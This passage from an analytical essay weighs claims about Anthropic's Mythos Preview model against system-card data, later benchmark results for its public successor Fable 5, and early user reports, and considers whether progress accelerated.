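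Two of Marcus's criticisms do not fit the system card well. He thought it telling that Anthropic had said little about overall capability, but the card has a long chapter of general results. He later wrote that the model was not even better at biology than the last one, but Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three of the card's scored virology tests. Two of these gains were tiny (0.79 to 0.81 and 0.91 to 0.94), while the third score rose from 0.48 to 0.57. Marcus's claim that Mythos Preview was not a general human-level intelligence is better supported, though Anthropic had not claimed that it was.

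Some of the model's admirers had also claimed more than the evidence supported. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had called it "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He withdrew that line in his reply to the critics. Anthropic had not published enough to show that the model could break into fully updated versions of the main operating systems, and iPhones are particularly hard to attack. Wiblin estimated a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities.

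He still defended the alarm. In his view, the public needs to know how capable models now are, and it matters little how much one release contributed. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, dangerous abilities were spreading faster than people had thought. That is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it doesn't support Anthropic's claim of a leap over the previous model, because a model can be dangerous without being much better than its predecessor.

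### What independent tests showed after June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. At last, people could test a model of this class themselves. Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview on its own index, so the public results check the April claims only indirectly. In each of these tests, it is compared with the best public models of the spring:

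| Test | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 157.7 | 161.7 (Pro version) | 162.5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 60 | 64.9 |
| APEX-Agents, a test of professional work | 42.5% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam, only tasks that Fable 5 answered itself | 15.8% | 23.8% | 22.8% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first, with the best score on five of its ten benchmarks. The size of its lead varied by test. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a large gain in software engineering. But on Mercor's APEX-Agents, the gain over Opus 4.8 was within the margin of error, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than both, at 49.6%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8 on Agents' Last Exam but slightly behind GPT-5.5.

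Mathematics was one of the clearest successes. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest level, where Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%. Anthropic had not reported FrontierMath results for Mythos Preview, so outsiders could not have known about this gain in April.

These results support the lower estimates of Mythos Preview's overall lead. If the slightly stronger Mythos 5 scored about 162 in its public form, Fable 5, then Point Estimate's figures of 160 to 161.5 for Mythos Preview look about right. Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score a little, because they sent some scientific questions to Opus 4.8.

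### What users said

Users had only three days with Fable 5 before the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it for several weeks. Zvi collected their first reactions, many of them enthusiastic, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Andrej Karpathy called Fable 5 as big a step as the one in November 2025. A programmer known as Taelin gave a more useful report, because he had tried the same job with older models. In eight hours, Opus 4.8 had made his code 6% to 34% faster on most benchmarks. In two hours, Fable 5 made it almost 19 times as fast on one benchmark and at least twice as fast on four others. He had not yet confirmed that Fable 5's code was correct.

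Others noticed a smaller improvement. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, found Fable 5 very good but less of a change than Anthropic's employees had led him to expect. He suggested that they rarely used other companies' models, and that they had hardly used Opus 4.8 at its highest setting because they already had Mythos. If so, they were comparing Fable 5 with weaker alternatives than the public had. Matt Parlmer called Fable 5 an incremental step after a day of difficult programming.

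Much of this disagreement came from differences in the work people gave Fable 5. Reviewers at Every, a technology publication, found that expert users thought it transformed their hardest tasks, while less experienced users struggled to find a use for it. Mike Konczal saw no notable improvement for amateurs building their own apps, but said it helped with his technical work in economics. Osmani, a software developer, judged it "genuinely ahead" on hard problems but found the safeguards a real nuisance. In METR's later pilot trial, which also used a demanding task, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6.

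### Which disputes the release settled

The release ended any serious doubt that Anthropic had a model well ahead of its own Opus line. In April, some people had suggested that the company made up Mythos Preview, but nobody could believe that after using Fable 5. The release also showed that Anthropic's lead over rivals was small and brief. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 62 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 on a newer version of its index. Anthropic's own Opus 5, at half the price, scored 63.

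Anthropic's later measurements have not borne out the fear that Mythos Preview was the start of much faster progress. Forecasting AI Futures had considered what would happen if time horizons began to double every month, though it thought an isolated jump more likely. On Anthropic's index, Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and Anthropic concluded that progress was "not further accelerating". A single step up in model size would produce this pattern. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's effect on the speed of the company's research was "in line with current trends", and that METR's test results were consistent with this. This evidence covers only five months, and most of it comes from Anthropic.

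Fable 5 routes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so its release did not give the public the abilities that Anthropic had warned about in April, and ordinary users could not test the claim that had made Mythos Preview famous. Marcus still took the release as proof that the warning had been a publicity routine, since a model "too dangerous to release" had gone on sale two months later.

Partners and specialist testers could still test Mythos Preview. On a set of long cybersecurity tasks from the testing company Irregular, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Opus 4.8 came out seven weeks after Mythos Preview and still completed fewer runs, which contradicts Parlmer's guess that Anthropic had simply moved the same abilities into its cheaper models. Nobody has published a test in which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 search the same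 unexamined software on the same budget, which would settle how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities.
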